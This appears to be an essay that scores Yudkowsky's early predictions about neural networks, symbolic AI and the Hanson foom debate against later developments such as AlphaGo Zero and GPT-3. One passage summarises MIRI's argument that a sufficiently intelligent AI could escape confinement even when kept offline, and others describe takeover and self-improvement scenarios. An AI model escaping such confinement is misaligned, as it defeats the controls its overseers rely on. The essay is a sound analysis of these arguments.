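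If three remarks such as the jibe about three decades, the voodoo doll and "no fan of neurons" were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, and the ratio would become 6³ : 4³ : 1³, or 216 : 64 : 1. With enough quotations, this method could make anyone nearly certain that Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail.

But the remarks are not independent. Suppose they all came from annoyance at the hype about neural networks, and the 60, 40 and 10 percent are the chances that he was annoyed. Suppose too that, once annoyed, he would have made all three remarks whatever he expected from the networks. Then we learn from the first remark that he was annoyed, and the other two add no evidence, so the ratio stays at 6 : 4 : 1.

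Yudkowsky's remarks were connected. In November 2008 he referred readers back to his 2007 example of the stock "new" idea. He used the earthworm example against network enthusiasts in both June and November. When he wrote that he was no fan of neurons, he added that this might be clearer from other posts.

A critic choosing quotations will also tend to choose scornful ones. Yudkowsky wrote in the same period that 30 years without real AI from neural networks didn't justify "any conclusions in particular." Suppose the probability that he would decline such an easy argument against neural networks was 20 percent if he expected them to fail, 50 percent if he had no firm view and 40 percent if he expected them to succeed.

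| Evidence | Expected failure | No firm view | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scornful remark | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Three, if independent | 77% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Three, if they share one cause | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Three independent remarks and the refusal | 57% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Three with one cause and the refusal | 33% | 56% | 11% |

If the scornful remarks are independent pieces of evidence, Yudkowsky most likely expected neural networks to fail, even given the refusal. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, he most likely had no firm view. The remarks overlap a great deal but aren't identical, so their weight is somewhere between these two cases.

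The answer also depends on the numbers. Someone might think a careful writer who expected failure would be just as willing to reject a bad argument for it, and so raise the 20 percent to 50 percent. With one shared cause, expecting failure then becomes the most likely belief again, at 56 percent. Expecting success is the least likely belief in every version.

### Scoring each kind of claim

Most of what Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in these posts is about whether particular arguments were sound, and the success of networks doesn't refute it. He was wrong to dismiss the brain as evidence, but that was a mistake in reasoning rather than a failed forecast.

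Yudkowsky's safety claims don't depend on neural networks failing, and they became more relevant once networks became powerful. Critics who quote the posts as though he had only ever called networks useless leave these claims out.

In these posts, Yudkowsky made no claim about when neural networks would succeed that is specific enough to check. Gwern may well be right that Yudkowsky expected success to come much later, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

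It would be unfair to say Yudkowsky predicted that neural networks would fail, but he was wrong about what building capable AI would require. He thought designers would have to be able to explain how their algorithm produced intelligence, and that a design would fail if its builder merely hoped it would work.

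## Did early safety thinkers expect hand-coded, symbolic AI?

Because Yudkowsky insisted that designers must understand how their AI works, some readers have concluded that he expected people to write one by hand. Clara Collier took this view in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk magazine. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Collier described the AIs in Yudkowsky's old blog posts as "hand-coded," each with its own "bespoke internal architecture."

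Collier complained that the technology had changed completely while Yudkowsky's conclusion had not. The book stresses that developers now grow AIs through a training process they don't understand, and gives this as a reason to expect AIs with strange values. But Yudkowsky already expected strange values in 2006, when, according to Collier, he assumed that people would craft AIs. She therefore doubted that the switch to growing them could matter much to his argument. This doesn't quite follow, since a person can hold a belief for one reason and later find a second, but it is fair to ask which reason his conclusion depends on.

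A commenter called Yarrow made a stronger claim under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yarrow quoted Collier and added that as late as 2015 or 2016, Yudkowsky had thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI.

"Hand-coded" and "symbolic" mean different things. A programmer can write by hand a program that contains no facts about the world and learns everything from data. Such a program is hand-coded in one sense, but it would not usually be called symbolic.

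### A memory of Facebook

Another reader replied that the claim about symbolic AI looked "made up," and quoted *Logical or Connectionist AI?* from 2008. In that post Yudkowsky wrote that GOFAI systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon."

Yarrow answered that the source was a Facebook group discussion in which Yudkowsky had said that deep learning wasn't the royal road to AGI. Yarrow also remembered him saying that symbolic approaches were more likely to get there, but didn't remember what kind of system he had in mind. Yarrow suggested that Yudkowsky might have distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI, or might have changed his mind since 2008. Someone asked Yarrow to find the post, and agreed that if Yudkowsky had said this, it would count against his record.

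On 18 January 2026 Yarrow added a correction to both comments. Yarrow had found the old exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, from around 2016 to 2018, and realized that he or she had misremembered "some important details." Yarrow asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable but left the details to a separate write-up, so the correction alone doesn't show whether Yarrow was wrong about symbolic AI, the wording or only the circumstances. Still, Yarrow has withdrawn the only evidence in the thread for the claim about 2015.

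The user who prompted Gwern's 2023 comment also remembered a Facebook discussion and used the same phrase about a royal road. The two accounts may come from one person or one discussion, so we shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

Even if remembered perfectly, the "royal road" remark would not have shown that Yudkowsky believed in symbolic AI. He could doubt both deep learning and symbolic AI, since he spent much of the 2008 post arguing that there were other options. One participant in the thread noted that people use "GOFAI" for anything from deduction with hand-written symbols to everything except deep learning. The broader usage includes many methods that the narrower one excludes, such as support vector machines and artificial evolution. If "symbolic" covers all of these, Yudkowsky did favor symbolic AI, but we learn almost nothing from that about what he expected.

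In the ordinary sense of the word, the claim is wrong. The sentence about the Moon is a capability claim, much plainer than anything he wrote about neural networks in those years. In it, he also gives GOFAI an absurd amount of hardware. Three weeks later he conceded that blind evolution could succeed on a machine that size, though he thought GOFAI would still fail on it.

The claim is no more accurate about the other people who wrote about advanced AI at the time. Moravec called the founding idea of symbolic AI a "giant mistake," and Bostrom and Legg both looked to the brain as a guide to AI. Hanson, the skeptic about foom, was the one who defended a major symbolic project.

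### Three ways to build a program that knows something

Whether Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI depends on which part of the AI people would code. Suppose we want a program to work out why a lawn is wet.

One method is to write the facts by hand, as Cyc's staff do. Somebody types in that rain makes grass wet and that sprinklers do too, and the program deduces that the grass will be wet after rain. For the program to estimate how likely it is to have rained, somebody has to write more rules.

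Another is to design a learning system by hand. In a Bayesian network, for example, a person draws arrows from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet grass," and the program estimates the probabilities from records. Suppose it rained on 73 of the last 365 days, or 20 percent, and the sprinkler runs on 30 percent of days regardless of the weather. If either one always wets the grass and nothing else does, the grass is wet on 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44 percent of days.

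When we see wet grass, the probability of rain rises from 20 percent to 0.2/0.44, or about 45 percent. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability falls back to 20 percent. The sprinkler would have wet the grass anyway, so the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain. This conclusion follows from the arrows and the numbers, though nobody wrote a rule that a running sprinkler should make us doubt it rained.

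The third method is to train a large network on an enormous number of records, with a program adjusting the weights until the predictions are good. The network may learn the same relationship between sprinklers and rain, but nobody drew the arrows, and it may have no single unit that represents the sprinkler.

| Method | What people write | What the data supply | What the builders understand |
|---|---|---|---|
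| Writing facts by hand (Cyc) | Facts and rules | Very little | Each statement |
| Designing a learning system (a Bayesian network) | The structure and the learning method | Probabilities, and sometimes the structure too | What each part stands for |
| Training a large network (GPT-4) | A general architecture and a training method | Nearly everything else | The training, but little of the result |

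A learning system also needs starting assumptions, which statisticians call priors. Designers can build these into a procedure without stating them as facts. A convolutional network, for instance, processes a cat in the left corner of an image the same way as a cat in the right corner, although its code contains no rule about cats or corners.

In their exchange about babies, Yudkowsky gave Hanson requirements such as Bayes' rule and modus ponens. These are methods of reasoning, which belong in the procedure, rather than facts about the world. They therefore aren't a plan for GOFAI, though they may sound like one.

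His approach in 2008 was therefore the second one. He admired Bayesian networks partly because people could either program them in advance or have them learn from data. When he argued that two AIs would form incompatible concepts of an apple, he assumed that each would learn the concept for itself. Collier's phrase "bespoke internal architecture" describes these imagined AIs well. Their design would be hand-coded, but they would learn most of what they knew.

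### "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK"

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had wanted people to write much more of the mind themselves. *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998) was a mailing-list reply to Emmanuel Charpentier, who had written that artificial neural networks were so simple, yet so effective at some tasks, that people could expect memory, analogy, imagination and intuition to emerge from them.

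Yudkowsky replied that classical AI and connectionism were both "flat wrong." He defined classical AI as the idea that computers think by manipulating symbols that carry meaning, and connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, so people have to catch it in a neural net. He didn't believe either approach would make thought appear by magic, and wrote, "Thought has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK."

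Charpentier had asked how anyone would program analogy. Yudkowsky pointed to Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves letter-string puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Copycat finds bonds between neighboring letters, such as *b* following *a*, collects bonded letters into groups, and describes the letter that changed as the rightmost one. It can then apply the same change to the new string and answer *ijl*. Yudkowsky thought a programmer could build analogy by breaking it into such elements.

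Copycat combines features of symbolic AI and neural networks. People wrote its concepts by hand, but activation spreads among them as it does in a network, and many small processes compete, with chance affecting the outcome. Yudkowsky's own design was also a mixture. He wanted an AI whose higher level could cope with conflicting beliefs and missing information, and could use the fast, stupid algorithms of classical AI as tools when it needed them.

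This post is the best evidence that early safety thinkers expected hand-coded AI, and it was badly wrong. Language models can make analogies even though nobody programmed the steps, as Christiano found when he tried one on the kind of puzzle that Copycat solves. Charpentier's guess about neural networks has held up better than Yudkowsky's reply to it.

But Yudkowsky was 19 when he wrote this, and he has since disowned predictions from that period, so it is weak evidence of what he expected in 2008. It also doesn't support the claim about symbolic AI, because he rejected that approach as firmly as he rejected neural networks.

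### The design of 2002

By his early twenties, Yudkowsky had a detailed theory of what kind of AI people should build. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialized subsystems that depend on one another. He arranged them in five levels: code, senses such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

He mainly criticized what he called "physics envy," the hope of finding one simple principle behind intelligence. He didn't think AI researchers should expect the kind of discovery that wins physicists Nobel Prizes. He blamed much of AI's past failure on projects that picked out a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and ignored the rest. He also joked that neural networks had at most the architecture of an earthworm's brain, a line he used again in his blog posts six years later.

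He had an argument for designing the whole system deliberately. Suppose an eye needs five genes, and each is present in a fifth of the population. If the genes are independent, only 1 in 3,125 (0.2⁵) will have all five and be able to see. Natural selection can't favor a part that is useless without four rare ones, so it has to build on parts that are already common, and each addition has to be useful immediately. A human designer can plan ahead and put in all five parts at once.

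The same argument suggests a worry about training neural networks. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights together, which natural selection can't do with genes, but it has no more foresight than evolution, so each step has to reduce the error immediately. In practice this has been a much smaller obstacle than the eye example suggests.

Yudkowsky thought about neural networks in almost these terms. He called them "generically" but not "generally" intelligent, because people could train them on any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power." Roughly, he meant any problem on which the available computers could make steady progress through small improvements. By that definition, far more powerful computers could widen the range of problems, but he didn't suggest that the range might grow to include general intelligence. Anyone who finds a forecast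 of large language models in his sentence is reading it in with hindsight.

In 2002, Yudkowsky thought neural networks and other traditional methods might be useful for propping up the early stages of an AI. He made an exception for semantic networks, which he considered "poisonous to AI research." Semantic networks, one of the main tools of symbolic AI, represent knowledge as words joined by labeled links.

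But he didn't reject all symbolic AI. He praised Lenat's Eurisko, which manipulated hand-written rules, because it could change itself. He guessed that its self-modifying rules were at least as general as neural networks, and complained that AI researchers had treated it as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its ideas. He despised semantic networks because he thought they were too simple to hold real knowledge.

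Yudkowsky expected a successful project to start with a complete but "imbecilic" mind, whose primitive subsystems already worked together. The AI could then help build the rest. "Hand-coded" describes this starting point, but the AI would have built most of the finished mind.

Nobody seems to have built anything important on the design, and the systems that succeeded apply one fairly simple method to everything, which he warned against. A programmer can write a basic transformer in a few hundred lines of code. He also argued that the pioneers of AI had been wrong to leave out the senses, yet GPT-3 learned to write essays and computer programs from text alone.

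However, he may have been right that intelligence is complicated. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and researchers who examine such networks find many different mechanisms inside. He was wrong that designers would have to plan this complexity, because training could produce it.

### Did he assume in 2006 that people would craft AI?

Collier wrote that Yudkowsky's old argument was about a sudden, extreme shift in values as an AI rapidly improved itself. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. As he remembered it, the argument was that nobody knew how to write the right values into an AI by hand, or how to design a process that would arrive at them. He couldn't recall Yudkowsky ever being optimistic about hand-coding values, or worrying only about whether the values would last.

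Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter supports part of each account. He worried, as Collier says, that an AI might damage its goals while rewriting its own code. But his example of an AI trained on pictures of smiles has the wrong goal from the beginning, so it can go wrong without its values shifting during takeoff.

The AI in that example is also grown rather than crafted, in the 2025 book's terms. When Hibbard complained in June 2006 that the example was unfair to his proposal, Yudkowsky answered that he was citing "a problem that is general to supervised learning and reinforcement." Supervised learning means training on labeled examples, so he meant a weakness of trained systems as a class. Since he was warning people about such systems, he can't have assumed that every AI would be crafted. He wanted people to craft a Friendly AI because he didn't trust the alternatives.

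Collier replied to Harms in the comments, mainly about takeoff. She accepted that her wording about foom had been too extreme, but still thought the book's argument needed a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. That dispute doesn't depend on whether Yudkowsky expected AI to be hand-coded. Her history correctly describes the kind of AI he hoped for, but she mistakenly treats it as the only kind he had considered.

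### How agnostic was he?

Duncan Sabien, another MIRI employee, gave a different answer to Yarrow in *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. He said he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky with authority, but that for as long as he had known him, Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. Yudkowsky would say with a "casual shrug" that one method wouldn't work or that another was less doomed, and some of these guesses turned out wrong. Sabien thought this had never mattered to the larger argument, because any AI powerful enough to end wars or cure aging would be very hard to make safe.

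In Sabien's view, deep learning only made alignment harder. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even if people built AI out of parts they thoroughly understood, and developers were now growing AIs they didn't understand. Sabien compared this with an older argument about confinement. MIRI had argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could escape even if its makers kept it off the internet and let only a few trusted people talk to it. Developers then connected their AIs to the internet anyway. Sabien thought it would be confused to conclude that MIRI had wrongly predicted careful developers, because MIRI had only assumed they would be careful for the sake of argument.

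This is a reasonable defense of some of the old posts, since assuming favorable conditions helps to show that a problem is hard. But it doesn't cover the remarks in which Yudkowsky said what he thought would work, such as the one about GOFAI and the Moon, or his insistence that a design would fail if its builder merely hoped it would succeed.

Sabien also borrowed an analogy from Yudkowsky. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, will win, even though nobody can predict its individual moves. In the same way, a person could be wrong about deep learning and still be right about the outcome.

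The analogy assumes that we already know we are playing against something like Stockfish. Yarrow and another commenter objected that whether an AI will be dangerous depends on how it works, so people who claim near certainty have to make assumptions about the technology. In her review, Collier had given the example of language models, which learn from human writing and might therefore have values closer to ours. This possibility doesn't arise for an AI that learned from something else. Sabien replied that the book's online supplement deals with this argument at length. Even if the supplement is right, answering the argument required discussing a particular way of building AI.

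Sabien did allow that architecture matters if only some designs make reliable alignment possible. This is a large exception, and Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario of 2006 depended on it. His fear applied to almost any architecture, but his plan for avoiding disaster required choosing the right one.

In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, a commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had been "pretty agnostic" in 2008 about which methods might lead to AGI, but had mostly or entirely ruled out things like Cyc. This account is more accurate than Sabien's because it includes that exception. It also fits Yudkowsky's December 2008 list of five proposals. He disliked all five but expected two to work eventually.

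Yudkowsky was also agnostic about what AI would be able to do before AGI. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether he had made any predictions about this between about 2008 and 2015. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that he wasn't supposed to know such things except in a "rare flash of predictability."

But in 2008 Yudkowsky repeatedly told other researchers that they couldn't succeed without understanding intelligence, which someone agnostic about methods has no grounds for saying. He did grant exceptions when he listed the alternatives one by one. "Agnostic" fairly describes his view of what other people might eventually get to work with enough time and hardware, but not his view of what they should build. He thought they should build an AI that learned for itself, using methods whose designers could explain why they worked.

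## Do Yudkowsky's later accounts of the debate match the transcript?

In 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that no early predictions about pre-AGI abilities came to mind. He also wrote that year that he had come off better than Hanson in the foom debate, judging by what had happened since. Both statements can be true. If Hanson had guessed that something would take 100 years and Yudkowsky 30, and it took nine, Yudkowsky would have been closer without having predicted it. Most of his later accounts claim that he was closer than Hanson, which is much easier to show than that he foresaw modern AI.

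He made the remark in an argument with Paul Christiano, who had offered to bet with him on almost any question about technology. Yudkowsky had written about people who had been taken in by Hanson and then surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano replied that if he and Yudkowsky expected the same things over the next five years, Yudkowsky couldn't later cite those years as support for his view. That rule is fair, and it also applies to the 2008 debate.

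Yudkowsky also credited other people with bold, correct predictions that he didn't claim to have made himself. He said that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had predicted that deep learning would work at all, and that Dario Amodei had predicted that adding layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of leveling off.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017, according to *Truth From Zero?* (2017). Earlier versions had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they learned from expert games first. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and started from random play. It used the network to guide a search through possible continuations, then trained the network to prefer the moves the search had favored, which made the next search better. People gave it the rules and the search procedure but no strategy, and it was superhuman within three days.

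Within days, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program's success favored his side. He wrote that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it, though Hanson had expected such knowledge to prevent rapid gains. A single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design. In two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far beyond any human, without any AI improving itself. On LessWrong he added that the situation looked "nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis" and much more like his own.

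Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's position is mostly accurate. He recalled that Hanson attributed the gap between people and chimpanzees more to accumulated culture than to a better brain design. In the 2011 debate, Hanson did say he was skeptical of "this architectural thing between humans and chimps," and he credited people's ability to work together (p. 463 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook).

Yudkowsky was less exact about his own words. MIRI's copy of the essay introduces the line "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap" with "I said," while the LessWrong copy has "I was like," which suggests a paraphrase. In 2011 he called the human brain "a completely crap design" because people fail simple logic puzzles (p. 470). That matches the claim about human intelligence, but AlphaGo Zero is evidence for the claim about accumulated skills.

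The comparison between three days and several centuries also needs care, because much of AlphaGo Zero's speed came from computing power. It played about 5 million games in three days, which at roughly 200 moves a game is nearly 4,000 moves a second. One LessWrong commenter estimated that 120 million people playing two games a day for 60 years would play about 5 trillion games, which made the program seem a million times as efficient as humanity. But one person playing at that rate would get through only about 44,000 games, less than a hundredth of what the program needed.

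Yudkowsky didn't claim to have predicted any of this. He wrote that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains," because reality was more extreme than his position. So he too underestimated AlphaGo Zero, though by less than Hanson did.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He said computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and said he had never meant that no more would appear. He said architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool, but people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, where the details matter more. He explained that he had meant this when he said architecture wasn't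 the key to AGI.

This is consistent with what he wrote in 2008, but it means a single program could do very little to change his mind. A reader who leaned toward Hanson suggested two findings that would: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long-run trend of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson himself said that big, lumpy innovations could change his view, as could evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

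The trend toward more capability without more complexity soon had better examples than AlphaGo Zero. After GPT-3 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's essay that a plain transformer with a lot of computing power was beating specialized programs, and that OpenAI had improved it greatly just by making it bigger. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, and a year later he guessed that GPT-3's lead had been a year or two. AlphaGo Zero's lead didn't last either, as Facebook released its own version of the method, with the code, in May 2018.

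Commenters under the essay also disagreed about whether the method would work on chess. Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to work with almost no changes. Another commenter, gjm, doubted it and suspected that a chess program would do best with no neural network at all. Less than two months later, DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for a day and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

gjm then estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish. That is about 12 doublings. If each doubling were worth 20 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, the same hardware would give Stockfish about 240 extra points, enough to score 80 percent against its old self. AlphaZero's reported score was slightly lower. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a win by a simple architecture doesn't settle whether the architecture or the hardware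 deserves the credit.

One reader pointed out in 2017 that everything a Go player needs to know is on the board, while people who have never been to China can learn about it only from what others say or write. The reader concluded that a general AI would get most of its knowledge from people. That was a better forecast of language models than anything in Yudkowsky's essay or Hanson's reply.

### The missing "Car Design Cortex"

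*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a stronger claim about the debate, which Yudkowsky made in his 2021 discussion with Ngo. He said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist" and had expected AIs to need separate training in many domains. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex," yet design cars anyway. People can't have evolved a brain region for designing cars, so they must be using more general abilities.

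The reviewer, who writes as 1a3orn, searched the ebook for "car," "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find the argument. The search covered the transcript of the 2011 debate, where Yudkowsky did base arguments on the brain. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* began as a listener's objections to what he said there. But the ebook leaves out parts of the debaters' comments, so Yudkowsky may have made the argument under one of the original blog posts, or in conversation. No earlier version of the phrase has turned up.

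Related ideas appear elsewhere. In the mailing-list post *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed giving an AI a special sense for computer code, which would notice small features first and then larger ones, as the visual cortex does with images. He was recommending a specialized module, so the post doesn't show him arguing that general abilities are enough. In 2017, a commenter under Hanson's reply made nearly the same argument Yudkowsky remembered, that people never evolved separate modules for physics, chemistry or computer science. The argument is typical of Yudkowsky, but until someone finds it in an earlier text, it is a recollection from 2021 and can't count as a prediction from 2008.

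Yudkowsky's account of Hanson is easier to check. In 2008 Hanson discussed nothing like GPT-3, but his remarks about Cyc and "raw data" leave little doubt that it would have surprised him. In 2011 he cited Peter Norvig's argument that no simple, elegant theory explains language, and took it as a sign that there was "no key architecture" (p. 475). GPT-3 suggests that he was half right, since its knowledge of language is a mass of detail but a simple architecture learned it.

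### Broad minds and simple designs

1a3orn took Yudkowsky to be claiming that he had predicted simple architectures would generalize very well, and concluded that he had probably not predicted this. But Yudkowsky had told Ngo that GPT-3 generalized more than he had argued *complex* architectures would, even though its architecture was simpler. He said this simplicity surprised him.

In a passage that the review quotes, Yudkowsky made a prediction about the breadth of what an intelligent system can do. He argued that an AI couldn't easily match people at biology research without being able to learn many other jobs too. He compared an AI that could do the research but not learn the other jobs to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He made an exception for programs like Deep Blue, which win in an inhuman, specialized way.

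A prediction of simplicity is about how people will build the system. Someone can expect a broad AI to need dozens of specialized parts, as Yudkowsky did in 2002 when he warned against looking for one simple principle behind intelligence. An AI that did brilliant biology research but could learn nothing else would count against a prediction of breadth, even if its design were simple. If every broad AI needed a hundred separately designed modules, that would count against simplicity but not against breadth.

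| System | Design | What one trained copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Specialized | Play chess |
| AlphaZero | Simple and reusable | Play the one game it trained on |
| GPT-3 | Simple and reusable | Many tasks involving text |

AlphaZero's designers used the same general method for chess, Go and shogi, but they had to train a separate, narrow network for each game. GPT-3 is much better evidence for Yudkowsky's side because a single trained network could do many things.

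Yudkowsky came closest to predicting simplicity in the 2011 debate. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) cites two of Yudkowsky's arguments from p. 444, that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte and that the brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, which is about 775 megabytes, or roughly 10 million lines of code. All the instructions for growing the brain and the rest of the body have to fit into that.

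This is an argument that a broad mind can have a compact design, and it deserves more weight than 1a3orn's verdict of "Claim probably not made" gives it. But as Garfinkel points out, a compact design might still need an enormous amount of computing power to work. Yudkowsky used the argument to support his expectation that a small team could succeed with a few insights. GPT-3 also had a compact design, but its developers needed a supercomputer.

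### Scaling "in a more boring way"

Yudkowsky was more candid about his mistake than his line about being closer than Hanson might suggest. In his second conversation with Ngo, he said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest reply to Hanson. He had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier, through "rapid scaling and generalization in a more boring way." He said that making progress on a problem by using 10,000 of Google's AI chips wasn't a familiar idea when he and Hanson were arguing. He partly blamed himself for letting an audience that took Hanson seriously influence him, instead of asking how reality might differ from his own view in either direction.

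Yudkowsky called this a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo objected that the argument had also assumed nothing else would make self-improvement less important, which made it an incorrect argument about the right subject. Yudkowsky accepted the point. In another conversation with Ngo, he granted that GPT-3 was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint," meaning Amodei's.

He also told Ngo that he had always presented self-improvement as a way for an AI to go far beyond human level, not as the way to reach it. The older texts don't fully support "always." In 2002 he wanted to start with an "imbecilic" mind that would help build the rest of itself. In the 2011 debate he imagined a small team in a basement whose AI becomes "smart enough to reprogram itself" and then rapidly becomes far more capable (p. 436). He didn't say there that the AI would be as capable as a person in every way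 before that rapid improvement began.

### Scoring one fixed document

1a3orn's 2023 review is the most careful attempt to score the debate. 1a3orn used only the ebook, to avoid choosing quotations that favored one side, and asked for each prediction whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. The review covers only questions on which there was already strong evidence. 1a3orn admitted to skimming some parts and invited readers to point out anything missing.

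| Question | 1a3orn's verdict | Objection from commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | Yudkowsky was right that it wasn't | One still backed it |
| Would AI come before ems? | Small advantage to Yudkowsky | One thought it too early to say |
| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | Hanson | Developers mostly start again from scratch |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Hanson | Yudkowsky meant improvements in what a system has learned |
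| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson was right to doubt it | Researchers' time was the real bottleneck |
| Is human content unimportant? | Unclear | Hanson should win, because language models imitate people |
| Do simple architectures generalize? | Claim probably not made | Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on general architectures |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson.

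The ebook spans five years, so using one document did not prevent confusion about dates. On how many insights AI would need, 1a3orn quotes Yudkowsky's estimates of about ten (p. 445) and perhaps one or two (p. 450). Both come from June 2011, as does most of the exchange about human content (pp. 448–449). Yudkowsky's remark that nobody knew which decade AI would arrive in (p. 682) is from 2013. The 2011 passages predate AlexNet, so they are still forecasts of a sort, but they are not from 2008.

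The objection about improvements depends on what Yudkowsky meant by "source code." He had argued that it is easier for an AI to modify its own code than to sell the modification to an AI with different code. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn pointed out that a better transformer would help everyone who uses transformers. One reply was that the relevant code is now in a network's weights, and that adjustments to one network's weights are nearly useless to another. This is a reasonable update of the argument, but Yudkowsky based the original on AI projects having incompatible architectures, and most projects now share the same one.

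A commenter noted that between 2012 and 2020 better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. Over the same period, the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. If both figures are right, computing power accounts for at least 70 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. But when another commenter asked whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a shipment of modern chips or from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, 1a3orn agreed that the paper would probably have helped more. That answer is closer to Yudkowsky's view of insight than the official score is.

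One commenter credited each debater on different points, which fits the evidence better than naming a single winner. In this commenter's view, Yudkowsky was obviously ahead on general architectures and on AI arriving soon, while Hanson was ahead on the importance of computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell to the world. Another thought Yudkowsky came off better overall, but listed his dismissal of "dumb, scaled, connectionist architectures" among his major mistakes. A third compared both debaters to astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that people will later read as correct predictions. That comparison is too harsh on the claims about Cyc, which had a clear outcome, but it describes the dispute about simple architectures well.

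### Garfinkel's second thoughts

Garfinkel was instead responding to Yudkowsky's claim in 2022 that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. He argued that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimate more than that of anyone else who had thought hard about the subject. He gave six examples, which he called cherry-picked, of what he considered Yudkowsky's overconfidence or failure to acknowledge mistakes, including the foom debate. He thought Yudkowsky had offered weak reasons in the debate for an extreme scenario, and that deep learning had since made that scenario look much less likely.

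Some details of this example don't match the text. Garfinkel presents the team in the basement as part of the 2008 debate, but Yudkowsky described it in 2011. Garfinkel also writes that Yudkowsky thought the economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. That figure was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel quotes this reply in a footnote and argues that even ten orders of magnitude would be extreme.

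He also attributes Yudkowsky's view to the AI of the time, which he describes as closer to traditional programming than to machine learning. But learning methods such as support vector machines were already standard in 2008, and Yudkowsky wanted an AI that learned. Yudkowsky neglected computing power more because of his own theory of intelligence than because of the field's habits.

Critics objected to the essay's main conclusion. One argued that anyone who says something original about a new subject will have a mixed record, and that people who never made large claims only look more reliable. Garfinkel answered that thinking innovatively and giving accurate probabilities are different skills.

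Ben Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to support his claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. He also regretted not explaining how he had found his examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and picked the cases that came to mind first. When he realized they might not be representative, he labeled them cherry-picked instead of doing a full survey.

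He still thought the record showed a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. But on foom, he now argued only that it had been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters hadn't yet answered many possible objections. Anyone can test that claim by reading the arguments of the time, without knowing how well neural networks later worked.
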